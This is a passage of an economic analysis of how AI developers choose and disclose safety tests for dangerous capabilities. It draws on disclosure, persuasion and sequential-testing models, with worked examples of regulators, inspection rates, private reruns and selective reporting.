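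A developer that can repair the problems a test finds needs less incentive to choose a strong test. Suppose that knowing the exact problem allows a $20 million repair, after which the regulator permits release. A test that misses a dangerous model then saves the developer only $20 million, so the developer will want the best test if its expected cost from releasing that model unrepaired is higher.

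A developer can lose from harm its model causes even if no court makes it pay. A thief might steal the model, or the model might damage the company's own systems, so the developer has to know what the model can do to decide how closely to guard it. Managers may also care about harm to other people. Both concerns raise the developer's loss from harm, as larger court-ordered damages would. But they give the developer a reason to learn the truth, not necessarily to publish it, and it could run a strong test in private and a weak one for the regulator.

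### Does a duty to disclose make firms look less?

Lawmakers can try to prevent this by requiring developers to disclose whatever they find, but developers may then prefer not to find anything. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings.

According to a well-known argument, no such duty is necessary. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out, the second best then does the same, and so on until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product. Economists call this unraveling. As Dranove and Jin explain, it assumes among other things that disclosure is free, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence and that sellers already know their own quality. The last assumption often fails for an AI developer,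 which has to test its model to learn its quality.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, let the seller decide whether to test, and reached a conclusion they call paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". A small example shows how this can happen. Customers pay $100 million for a model that is certainly safe, and $1 million less for each percentage point of risk that it is dangerous. They see a 30% risk in an untested model, so it sells for $70 million. A perfect test costs $1 million, and customers cannot see whether the developer has run it.

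Without a duty to disclose, a developer could test in secret, earn $100 million if the model proves safe, and otherwise keep quiet and collect the $70 million that customers pay for an untested model. That averages $91 million, so every developer tests. Customers come to expect this and treat silence as proof of danger, so even a reluctant developer has to test. With a duty to disclose, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they go on paying $70 million. Testing would also bring in $70 million on average, minus its cost, so no developer tests.

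Bar-Gill and Porat note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2017) that Matthews and Postlewaite assume free testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell give each firm its own testing cost, which customers cannot observe. To adapt the example, suppose the test costs half of the developers $1 million and the other half $40 million. Without a duty, only the first half test. Out of 100 developers, 35 announce that their models are safe. The other 65 say nothing, including 15 that know their models are dangerous and 50 that did not test. In total, 30 of the silent developers have dangerous models. Customers cannot tell which ones, so they pay $54 million for a model from any silent developer.

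Polinsky and Shavell prove that firms always gain more from testing when they may keep the results quiet. In their model, a firm can adjust its price to what it learns, so testing has some value to the firm even under a duty to disclose, but when demand is linear the firm receives only half of the information's social value. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose helps buyers make full use of what firms know, while the freedom to keep quiet leads more firms to discover and announce good news. They could not find a simple condition for determining which effect is larger.

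*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) argues that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, even though this duty makes them search less, because sellers who may keep quiet spend too much looking for good news. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that this result assumes that the buyer and seller start with the same information and that the seller has all the bargaining power. *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) varies the bargaining power. Applying the result to AI raises a further difficulty, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. The model's price need not reflect that harm, so the developer's incentive to investigate it need not either.

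The case for letting firms withhold bad results also looks weaker for AI, because it rests on the value of good news, and the public most needs to hear about danger. Bar-Gill and Porat give the example of a homeowner who suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor. If bad news is more useful because it allows repairs, a duty to disclose leads the wrong owners to investigate. Owners of sound houses hire surveyors to show that their houses are sound, while owners who fear the worst avoid surveys. Letting owners withhold bad results leads to more surveys, but buyers never see the bad ones. This freedom is more useful when the owner can make the repairs before the sale, as an AI developer sometimes can.

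Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose only after the sale. This encourages more investigation than a duty to disclose before the sale, but less than no duty at all. The equivalent for AI would be disclosure after release, which would be of little use if the developer had published the model for anyone to download, because the developer could not take the model back.

According to *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018), stricter enforcement of disclosure rules reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from searching for information.

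In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the effect of a duty to disclose on testing depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk, so the duty has no effect on testing. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it made the product carelessly. Firms take enough care to avoid paying, and the duty discourages testing, as it does without liability. The strict-liability result applies to AI only to the extent that developers can compensate everyone they harm, which is doubtful for a catastrophe.

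Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also require disclosure, and nothing would be lost. But they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A law that only required AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities would likewise let them choose how sensitive the tests are.

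A release rule can also keep a disclosure duty from deterring testing. The duty deters testing when a developer can release a model without testing it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's developer must report every result honestly, but it still chooses a sensitivity of 74% because an untested model stays off the market. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) also study sellers that start out uninformed and may stay silent, and how a certification standard can improve the tests they choose.

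The predictions below apply when other conditions stay the same. They are inferences about AI developers from the models or arguments in the last column.

| Condition | Predicted test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow release unless a test shows danger | None, or a weak one | Kamenica and Gentzkow's model |
| The rules forbid release until a test makes danger unlikely | Just strong enough to persuade | Kamenica and Gentzkow's model |
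| The developer can accept safeguards costing K without testing | None if the test costs more than 0.778K | Running example |
| The regulator has several levels of safeguards | One whose alarms lead to safeguards, not refusal, if safeguards are cheap enough | Running example |
| The developer privately expects a good result, and others see and reward a hard test | Strong | Wong and colleagues; Gill and Sgroi |
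| Publicity rewards a striking capability and officials do not react | Sensitive, with many false alarms | Leicht's argument, with the prosecutor example |
| The developer expects a dangerous release to cost it more than the release is worth | As strong as it can get | Running example |
| The developer must disclose results but may release without testing, and pays for little of the harm | Less testing than without the duty | Matthews and Postlewaite; Polinsky and Shavell |
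| The developer must disclose results and cannot release without persuasive evidence | Just strong enough to persuade | Kamenica and Gentzkow's model |

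## What changes when outsiders cannot see how hard the developer looked?

The developer in the running example chose a 74% test because the regulator could see how sensitive it was. Outsiders usually know less. A company may announce that it tested a model and found no dangerous capability, without saying how thoroughly it tested. Or it may fully describe every test it publishes but publish nothing about a particular danger, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found something or has no result. These two gaps affect the developer's choice of test in quite different ways.

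### A clean result from a test nobody else can see

Suppose the regulator learns whether the result was clean but not how sensitive the test was. As before, the prior is 30%, the threshold is 10% and a release is worth $100 million. Tests are free and raise no false alarms.

If the regulator trusts the developer to run a test with 74% sensitivity, it permits release after a clean result. A developer that does run this test gets permission 77.8% of the time. One that secretly runs a test with 50% sensitivity gets it 85% of the time, and one whose test cannot detect anything always gets it, so the developer's best choice is a test with no sensitivity. It can set tasks that even a dangerous model would fail, then truthfully report that its model failed them.

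The regulator can foresee that if it assumes any sensitivity high enough to justify release, the developer does better by testing less. A clean result is therefore no evidence of safety, so the probability of danger stays at 30% and the regulator refuses every model. The developer's chance of release falls from 77.8% to zero.

In this example, only the developer loses. It loses an average of $77.8 million per model, and would pay up to that amount for a way to prove how hard it had looked. The regulator gained nothing on average from the 74% test, so it loses nothing when that test disappears. The regulator would also lose if the missing test were a better one, such as the 88% test that the developer chose when unsure of the threshold.

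A regulator can still trust a clean result if it knows that the developer expects to lose more than it gains from a dangerous release, and so has its own reason to find out whether the system is dangerous.

### How often an inspector must catch a weak test

An inspector could check the developer's records or repeat part of its work. Suppose that if a developer ran a weaker test than it claimed, the inspector exposes this with probability a, and the regulator then refuses release. A developer that runs a worthless test always gets a clean result, so it wins release with probability 1 − a. A developer that honestly runs the 74% test wins release 77.8% of the time. Honesty therefore makes release at least as likely once a is at least 22.2%.

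That figure is also the probability that the honest test raises an alarm (74% of 30%). The developer skimps to avoid alarms, so the risk of refusal from inspection must be at least as high as the chance of an alarm. For a prior p and a threshold t, the required probability is (p − t)/(1 − t). It rises from 5.6% at a prior of 15% to 55.6% at a prior of 60%, so inspectors have to be better when the model is more worrying.

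The share of shortfalls the inspector must catch also depends on costs and penalties. If the honest test costs $10 million and the worthless one is free, the inspector must catch 32.2%. If the honest test is free but getting caught brings a $100 million fine as well as a refusal, the inspector needs to catch only 11.1%.

The calculation optimistically assumes that a small shortfall is as easy to spot as a large one. Suppose instead that the chance of exposure grows in proportion to the shortfall, and reaches a only when the test detects nothing. The developer then has an incentive to trim its test slightly unless a is at least 28.6%. With a at 25%, for example, the developer does best by cutting the test's sensitivity from 74% to 56%. The regulator would foresee this, put the probability of danger after a clean result at 16%, and refuse release. Inspection that catches large shortfalls but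 misses small ones can therefore leave the developer no better off than no inspection.

### When silence could mean a bad result or no result

DeMarzo and colleagues analyse a seller whose published results do reveal the test behind them. At first, the seller knows no more than the buyers about its product's quality. It privately picks a test, which produces either a result the seller can prove or nothing provable, perhaps because the test was inconclusive or did not finish in time. The seller then publishes the result or stays silent. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given what they have seen. They cannot verify that a test produced nothing, so a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none.

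Buyers draw correct inferences, so the average price equals the product's average value whatever test they expect the seller to run. The seller still cares which test it runs, because buyers who see no result also don't see which test it chose.

A test's silence price is the price buyers would pay a silent seller if they knew it had run that test. Suppose buyers expect test A, and test B has a lower silence price. A seller that openly switched to B would still earn the average value. A seller that switches secretly gets the same prices as an open switcher when it publishes, but gets A's higher silence price when it stays silent, so it earns more than the average value. Because sellers gain by abandoning A, buyers cannot keep expecting it, and the only stable choice is the test with the lowest silence price.

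The same reasoning explains which results the seller hides. It publishes every result that would bring more than the silence price and conceals the rest. If it hid a better result or published a worse one, the average quality in the cases where it stays silent would rise. The seller's choices of test and of what to publish therefore minimise the value that buyers infer from silence. DeMarzo and colleagues call this the minimum principle and regard it as a generalisation of unraveling.

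Suppose, for example, that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that a test measures it exactly but yields nothing provable half of the time. Let x be the silence price. Half of all sellers are silent because they have no result, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share of x/2 are silent because their result was below x, and their average quality is x/2. The average over both groups must equal x:

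x = [½ × ½ + (x/2)(x/2)] / (½ + x/2).

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or 0.414. Buyers mark a silent seller down only from 0.5 to 0.414, because many silent sellers have nothing to report.

A seller could also use a pass/fail test, which shows only whether quality is above a pass mark. If this test also yields nothing provable half of the time, and sellers that fail stay silent, it might give the following results.

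| Pass mark | Value inferred from silence | Value inferred from a pass | Share of sellers that publish a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.600 | 40% |
| 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0.438 | 0.850 | 15% |

Buyers pay a silent seller the least when they expect a pass mark of 0.414. If they expected a pass mark of 0.7, they would pay a silent seller 0.438. The seller could then secretly lower its pass mark to 0.438 and earn 0.517 on average instead of 0.5, so it would not keep the mark at 0.7.

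The pass/fail test with a mark of 0.414 has the same silence price as the exact measurement. Only the hidden results affect the silence price, so it makes no difference whether the seller publishes a precise score or just "pass". If the simple test is cheaper or more likely to yield a provable result, sellers prefer it. A pass/fail test that gave no provable result 40% of the time instead of 50% could lower the silence price to 0.387, and sellers would choose it over the exact measurement. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore expect simple certificates to dominate markets in which sellers choose the test. They also find that sellers set the pass mark too low for buyers to learn as much as they could, and argue for a minimum standard on that basis.

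In other respects, secrecy helps the public. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that if one test is both more reliable and more informative than another, its silence price is at least as low, so sellers tend to prefer the better test. A seller benefits from a test whose results vary widely, because it can publish the good ones and hide the bad ones.

Sellers may also test when they would rather not, because buyers can't see which test they chose. If buyers could see this, sellers would earn 0.5 on average with or without a test, and would avoid any test that cost money. When buyers can't see it, a seller that skips the test earns only 0.414, so it will pay up to 0.086 to take the test, even though sellers as a group gain nothing from testing.

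Some sellers profit when the costs of testing differ. DeMarzo and colleagues give an example in which products are good or bad with equal probability. About 47% of sellers find the test worth its cost and earn 0.567 on average before paying for it, while a seller that reports no result earns 0.439. Sellers that can test cheaply gain at the expense of those that can't. If a single outside certifier designs the test and charges a fee, it sets a slightly higher pass mark, but the fee reduces the share of sellers that take the test to 30%.

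### Silence before a regulator

The seller in this model earns a price that rises steadily with buyers' opinion of its product. An AI developer facing customers or investors may be in the same position, but one facing a regulator with a single threshold is not. Suppose the developer has one attempt at a test, the attempt yields nothing provable half of the time, and the regulator sees the test behind any published result. At a prior of 30%, silence always leads to refusal, so hiding an alarm gains the developer nothing. To win release, it must publish a clean result from a test with a sensitivity of at least 74%. It therefore chooses the 74% test, as it did when the regulator could see everything, and wins release 38.9% of the time. When release is forbidden by default, forcing a developer to describe the tests behind its clean results therefore does more than forcing it to publish its alarms.

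In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2023) studies a sender who does not know what an audience requires to accept a project rather than reject it. The audience could also be a crowd of customers with different requirements. As in the previous model, a published result reveals its test, and the sender can hide a result by claiming to have none. Shishkin compares the case where the audience always sees which test the sender chose with the case where it sees the test only if the sender publishes a result.

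If tests often yield no evidence, the sender chooses a pass/fail test whether or not the audience can see the choice, but sets a higher pass mark when the choice is hidden. As tests become more reliable, the pass mark falls if the choice is hidden and rises if it is public. It falls in the hidden case because the audience becomes more suspicious of silence, which gives a sender with a mediocre result more reason to prove that it is at least mediocre. Once tests are reliable enough, the sender chooses the same test in both cases, one that reports middling quality exactly but gives all the worst cases one result and all the best cases another.

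So a test need not be lax just because the developer's choice of it is hidden. In the example with the unseen sensitivity, the developer could pass off a worthless test as a good one, but Shishkin's sender cannot, because its evidence includes a description of the test that nobody can fake. The result applies to a developer only if its report also includes such a description, and the name of a benchmark and a score are not enough.

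### Developers that can only partly bind themselves

A developer may be able to promise an honest report most of the time but not always. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) describes a model by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin in which the sender communicates through an intermediary and can influence that intermediary with some probability. In an AI company, the intermediary might be an evaluation team that normally reports what it finds but that managers can sometimes overrule.

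Suppose the regulator can see the team's test, but managers have a 10% chance of being able to replace its report with a clean one, and do so whenever they can. To make up for the suppressed alarms, the team must run a test with a sensitivity of 82%, and the developer still wins release 77.8% of the time. The developer can offset a higher chance of suppression with a better test until that chance reaches 25.9%, when the test must be perfect. Above that, no test can bring the probability of danger after a clean report down to 10%, and the regulator refuses every model.

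Outsiders may also be able to check a developer's overall record but not each result. Lin and Liu, in *Credible Persuasion* (2022), assume that the receiver observes how often the sender gives each message, so the sender can cheat undetected only in ways that leave those frequencies unchanged. If the frequencies change, the receiver can punish the sender by treating its test as uninformative.

In the running example, the regulator would expect 200 alarms from 900 models, so it would notice if a developer raised none. The developer could still swap results, giving clean ones to dangerous models and alarms to safe ones. It gains nothing by swapping if every release is worth the same, but it could profit if dangerous models sell better, which is plausible when the dangerous ability is also commercially useful. The developer could then give clean results to all 270 dangerous models and only 430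 safe ones. The number of alarms would still be 200, but 39% of the models with clean results would be dangerous.

A developer that has to pay for its tests would also rather raise 200 alarms at random than run them, so a plausible number of alarms does not prove that it tested carefully. If the developer releases only a few models a year, its record is also too short for the regulator to judge whether its alarms are suspiciously rare.

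In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who tests in private and publishes only the results it likes, each with its test, can do as well as if it had committed to a public test and an honest report. This holds if the sender can always run at least one test and the receiver has a response that the sender likes no better than any outcome it would get under full commitment. For a developer that only wants release, the regulator's refusal is such a response. The regulator allows for hidden results by demanding stronger evidence from the ones it sees, and the developer designs its tests accordingly.

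In the running example, this equivalence breaks down if there is any chance that the developer cannot run a test. The regulator will then sometimes refuse a safe model for lack of evidence, which never happens with the 74% test under full commitment. The effect is small when that chance is small. With one attempt and a 10% chance of having no result, the developer gets the model released 70% of the time instead of 77.8%.

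Dai, Fudenberg and Pei find a further limit in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), where the sender runs a public test and can then gather more evidence in private. Roughly, when the sender always wants the receiver to be more optimistic, it is guaranteed the full-commitment payoff only if the test it would choose under full commitment always leaves the receiver with a credible belief.

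Under the earlier rule with several levels of safeguards, the developer's best test often left the probability of danger at 50%, and the regulator then permitted release with safeguards. But a developer in that position could look privately for proof that its model was safe and publish any it found. The regulator would therefore become more suspicious of developers that offered no proof, put the probability of danger for their models above 50%, and refuse release. This problem does not arise under a single threshold, because an alarm from the 74% test already proves danger.

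### What people do in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people behave when they can only partly bind themselves. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates for 24 sessions. Each round began with a random draw from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball corresponds to a safe model, and the sender to a developer that wants its model released whether or not it is safe.

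Before learning the colour, the sender publicly chose a reporting rule, such as "report red whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue". The sender then learned the colour and could secretly change the rule. The public rule determined the message with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session, and the receiver knew this probability. In half the treatments senders could misreport the colour, and in the other half they could only reveal or withhold it. The students played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

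To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess that an ideal receiver applying Bayes' rule would make. A correlation of 1 means the sender revealed everything, and 0 means the messages were useless. The theory predicts the following values.

| Chance that the public rule applies | Senders can misreport | Senders can only withhold |
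|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Commitment therefore has opposite effects under the two kinds of rule. Senders who can misreport need it to be believed at all. If senders can only withhold, they are already under pressure to disclose because receivers treat silence as bad news, and commitment lets them reveal less.

The students' behaviour changed in the predicted directions. In the sessions with 80% commitment where senders could misreport, the average correlation was 0.43 for their public rules and 0.02 for their secret revisions. Those secret revisions are the closest the experiment comes to a test of unknown sensitivity, and they conveyed almost no information. Where senders could only withhold, the correlation was 0.83 for the public rules and 0.99 for the secret revisions. Across treatments, more commitment led senders to reveal more if they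 could misreport and less if they could only withhold.

The size of the effects did not always match the theory. With full commitment, the ability to misreport should make no difference, yet senders revealed more when they could not misreport. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders act as if they could not bind themselves. Such senders reveal nearly everything when they can only withhold, and very little when they can misreport. Neither an aversion to lying nor receivers' mistakes with probability could explain the whole pattern. Fréchette and colleagues see it as a new reason for policies that make misreporting harder. For AI assessments, this suggests that rules on verifiable reporting could increase what developers reveal even where the theory predicts no effect. But the participants were students playing for $2 against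 strangers, with no lawyers, reputation or costly tests to consider, so the direction of these effects is a better guide than their size.

The models of silence also depend on receivers being suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold what they knew. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Fréchette and colleagues cite studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards in which unraveling also failed outside the laboratory.

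In the example with quality between 0 and 1, buyers who inferred nothing from a seller's silence would pay a silent seller 0.5. Sellers would then publish only results above 0.5, and would earn an average of 0.563 for products worth an average of 0.5. The products of silent sellers would be worth only 0.417 on average.

Misplaced trust does more harm when a regulator cannot see a test's sensitivity. If the regulator keeps assuming that developers use the 74% test when they use a worthless one, it releases all 900 models in the running example, including the 270 dangerous ones. On the earlier scale, where a safe release counts as +1 and a dangerous one as −9, it loses 1,800 units compared with refusing every model. It may also be slow to notice, because it judges only a few models a year and so gets little of the repeated feedback that the students needed.

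## Can a developer test again until it gets the result it wants?

The developer in the running example has so far used a single test. Real developers can extend a test, repeat it or stop it early, and they usually know the results so far when they decide. How much they gain depends mainly on whether the regulator sees every run.

### Testing in public until the news is good

The developer could replace its one test with a long series of small, public ones. Each result would raise or lower everyone's estimate of the probability of danger, which starts at 30%, and the developer would stop as soon as it reached 10%. Deciding whether to continue based on the results so far is called optional stopping. It doesn't guarantee release, because a lucky streak long enough to bring the probability down to 10% may never come.

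Repeated testing cannot raise the chance of release above 77.8%. The regulator's posterior must still equal its prior on average, and by the optional stopping theorem, no rule for when to stop can change that average. The theorem's conditions hold here because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. The regulator's probability that the model is safe starts at 70% and must reach 90% for release. If it reaches 90% with probability q, its final value averages at least 0.90q. That average must still be 70%, so q is at most 0.70/0.90, or 77.8%, the same limit as for a single test that the developer designs freely. About three quarters of dangerous models never get the run of good results needed for release, because bad results accumulate too fast.

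To reach this limit, the developer must keep testing until danger is practically certain. If each test moves the probability of danger only slightly, and the developer gives up when that probability rises to b, its chance of release is (b − 0.30)/(b − 0.10).

| Developer gives up at | Chance of release | Dangerous models released, out of 900 | Safe models abandoned, out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
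| Near certainty | 77.8% | 70 | 0 |
| 80% | 71.4% | 64 | 51 |
| 60% | 60% | 54 | 144 |
| 50% | 50% | 45 | 225 |

As with the single test, the regulator gains nothing on average in any row.

Brocas and Carrillo studied this kind of influence in *Influence Through Ignorance* (2007). In their model, one person decides when evidence stops arriving, but cannot distort it and knows nothing that others don't. They call that person's gain "rents of public ignorance" and compare it to a committee chairman's power to end a discussion and call a vote. Our developer gains in this way by stopping at 10%, because another month of tests would have exposed some of the models it releases. According to a news release from USC, the researchers' university, competing sources of information shrink this influence and can eliminate it. If an outside tester kept testing until the truth was clear, the developer's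 chance of release would fall to 70%.

### Who decides when there is enough evidence

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds costs and delay. A drug company pays for as long as its research continues, and everyone sees the results. The evidence tends to improve if the drug is good and worsen if it is bad, with random noise around the trend. The company earns the same from approval either way, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one.

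Under its best policy, the company keeps testing until the evidence is either favourable enough to apply for approval or bad enough to abandon the drug. The statistician Abraham Wald derived this kind of two-boundary rule in the 1940s for one person who both pays for the data and makes the final decision. Henry and Ottaviani's benchmark is a planner who solves Wald's problem using the combined gains and losses of the company and the regulator. They then divide the planner's powers between the two and ask who should hold which.

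If the company may apply only once and the regulator must decide immediately, the regulator approves whenever approval is at least as good as refusal, which in the running example means at 10%. As costs and delay approach zero, the outcome converges to that of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, even though the company never committed to a test design. It doesn't need to commit because the stopping rule that was best at the start remains best throughout. Henry and Ottaviani see this arrangement in the early days of American drug regulation, when doctors and patients had to decide based on whatever evidence a company offered.

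A regulator that can ask for more evidence will do so. At 10% it is indifferent, so it loses nothing by waiting, and the next results might improve its decision. The company then needs stronger evidence, so it gives up sooner. This resembles the system that followed a 1938 law, passed after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people.

A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance does better still. Henry and Ottaviani associate this power with the 1962 reforms that followed the thalidomide disaster. Such a regulator picks a standard stricter than 10%, but more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case. Suppose the developer gives up once danger looks 40% likely under a 2% standard, but only once it looks 60% likely under a 5% standard. On the earlier scale (+1 for a safe release, −9 for a dangerous one), the regulator gains 189 units per 900 models from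 the 2% standard and 245 from the 5%. The developer's chance of release also rises, from 26% to 55%. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides prefer a committed standard to case-by-case demands.

Under a more flexible rule from McClellan (2017), the regulator keeps its initial standard until the company is about to quit because of bad results. It then gradually relaxes the standard to keep the research going, but never so far that approval would do more harm than good. A company with worse results thus faces an easier standard, which an official might find hard to defend in public.

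Surprisingly, the single application, which gives the regulator the least power, produces the highest total welfare when research costs more than a certain amount. With enough impatience, it does so however little research costs. When research is expensive, companies abandon too many good drugs under every arrangement, and stricter standards make this worse. If research were free and instant, a committed regulator would demand proof and get it, so it would clearly do better than one that accepts 10%.

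This argument is weaker for AI than for drugs, because total welfare here includes the developer's profit. If a safe release is worth $100 million to the public, a dangerous one costs the public $900 million, and the developer earns $100 million either way, the planner would release at up to a 20% probability of danger. If the developer earns only $10 million, the planner's cut-off is 11%, close to the regulator's. The costs that favour leniency also have to be large relative to the stakes, and a two-month test may cost little compared with the harm from a dangerous model.

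### Reruns that nobody sees

Suppose the developer tests in private and reports only a clean run. The regulator knows the test has a sensitivity of 74% and no false alarms, but not how many times the developer ran it. If misses are independent across runs, a dangerous model passes at least one of n runs with probability 1 − 0.74ⁿ.

| Runs allowed | Chance that a dangerous model gets a clean run | Probability of danger after a reported clean run | Dangerous models released, out of 900 |
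|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 10% | 70 |
| 3 | 59% | 20% | 160 |
| 5 | 78% | 25% | 210 |

The last column assumes a regulator that takes the report at face value. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* calls the conclusion such a reader draws from the published results alone the "naive belief". Here it is 10% in every row.

In this example, a developer that reruns the test after an alarm knows it is trying to release a dangerous model, because the test never raises false alarms. Real tests do, so a developer can tell itself, sometimes correctly, that the first alarm was false. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A model that fails a task by chance may well solve it on the next attempt, but one that lacks a necessary tool will fail every time. Rerunning the test then gives the developer no extra chance of a clean result, because the first run would already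 be clean.

If the regulator knows that developers get three attempts, it can require a test with a sensitivity of 90%, or 94% if they get five. A dangerous model then has a 26% chance of passing at least once, as before. When the regulator doesn't know the number of attempts, it can still correct for the likely number. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants to be 75% sure that it is good. If the number of experiments the seller can run is random and secret, and averages two, the seller has to show a result that would normally imply an 83% chance that the product is good, which the buyer discounts to 75%.

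### Why secrecy can improve the evidence

The buyer in that example only breaks even, because chance limits how many experiments the seller can run. If the seller can run as many as it likes but must pay for each one, secrecy can leave the buyer better informed.

In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), an agent pays for each experiment, sees the result privately and hides the unfavourable ones. The decision-maker approves if the agent presents enough favourable results. Suppose an AI developer pays $1 million for each run of a safety test, and a run comes out clean, with no alarm, 80% of the time for a safe model and 20% of the time for a dangerous one. Each clean result then costs an average of $1.25 million if the model is safe and $5 million if it is dangerous. Collecting 25 of them costs about $31 million for a safe model and $125 million for a dangerous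 one, and the second figure is more than a release is worth. The developer may not know at first whether its model is safe, but it learns from the alarms and gives up when there are too many. The regulator never sees the alarms, but it can infer from the 25 clean results that there were probably few.

Felgenhauer and Schulte find that an agent must present a greater number of favourable results to persuade others if it has more to gain or its experiments cost less. So the same evidence can be less convincing when it comes from a company with more at stake. An agent that can report only a limited number of results cannot persuade anyone if its stakes are too high.

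That is discouraging for automated AI tests. If a run costs $10,000 and a release is worth $100 million, the regulator would have to demand more than 2,000 clean results to make collecting them unprofitable for a developer that knew its model was dangerous. Those results would also have to be independent, which is unlikely if they come from the same few tasks.

Developers can improve the test itself instead of accumulating results. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment after seeing the results of the previous ones. Leaving aside equilibria that both sides could improve on, they find that the sender persuades less often and the receiver gets better information when experiments are private than when they are public. The receiver's decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise.

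In the running example, suppose the developer can run any test as often as it likes, for $5 million a time. After an alarm on the 74% test, another attempt has a 26% chance of winning a $100 million release, so the developer will keep trying until it passes. The regulator foresees this and ignores the result. It can trust a clean result only if the test is sensitive enough that a second attempt isn't worth the money, which requires a sensitivity of at least 95%. A clean result on that test leaves a 2.1% probability of danger, well below the 10% the regulator would accept if testing were public, and the chance of release falls to 71.5%. If a release were worth $200 million, the required sensitivity would rise to 97.5%.

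The regulator can make this inference only if it knows how sensitive the reported test is and roughly what a rerun costs.

### A developer that would withdraw a dangerous model itself

Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gives a different reason to allow private tests. The company in this model would withdraw a product it knew to be unsafe, perhaps because of liability or reputation, but it tolerates more risk than the regulator. Herresthal applies the model to studies of medicines already on sale.

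Consider 900 released AI models, each with an 8% chance of being dangerous. The regulator withdraws a model if that chance exceeds 10%. A further test proves half of the dangerous models dangerous and 70% of the safe ones safe, and is inconclusive for the rest. An inconclusive result raises the chance of danger to 13%, so the regulator would withdraw the model. The developer would choose to withdraw a model only if the chance exceeded 50%.

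| | No further test | Private test | Public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models left on the market | 72 | 36 | 0 |
| Safe models withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 248 |
| Net value to the regulator | 180 | 504 | 580 |

The regulator would most like a public test, but the developer would rather not test at all than risk losing so many safe models to inconclusive results. If the test is private, the developer runs it, withdraws the 36 models that prove dangerous and says nothing about the rest. A model it says nothing about then has a 4% probability of being dangerous, so the regulator lets it stay on the market. Both sides are better off than they would be without the test.

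If the developer's own limit were 15% instead of 50%, it would rather test publicly than not test at all. A private test would then be worse for the regulator, because privacy would only let the developer hide inconclusive results. Herresthal concludes that compulsory registration of studies helps regulators when the conflict of interest is small and can hurt both sides when it is large.

A regulator can also inspect private results some of the time. In this example, the developer with the 50% limit would still run the test if the regulator saw the full results up to 17% of the time. Herresthal derives the best inspection rate for the general case, which falls as the two sides disagree more.

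None of this helps if the developer only wants to release its AI system. Herresthal notes that private and public testing then lead to the same outcome in the model. The argument for private testing therefore depends on whether the developer would withdraw a system after finding it dangerous.

### When the reported run is the best of many

When a test gives a score, a developer can run it several times and report only the best one. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, ask whether the best results from a larger set are more or less informative than the same number of results picked at random. The answer depends on how the random errors are distributed, and the reader must know how many results there were to choose from.

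If errors follow a normal distribution, reporting the best run instead of a random one gives more information to a reader who knows how many runs there were. The best of five runs overstates the truth by an average of 1.16 standard deviations. Once the reader subtracts this, the remaining error has a standard deviation of only 0.67, compared with 1 for a single random run. Averaging all five runs would reduce it to 0.45, so the reader would still prefer to see them all. If the errors include occasional large flukes in the developer's favour, the best run is more likely to be one of them, and selection can make the report less informative than a random run. In either case, a reader who doesn't know the number of runs cannot make the right correction.

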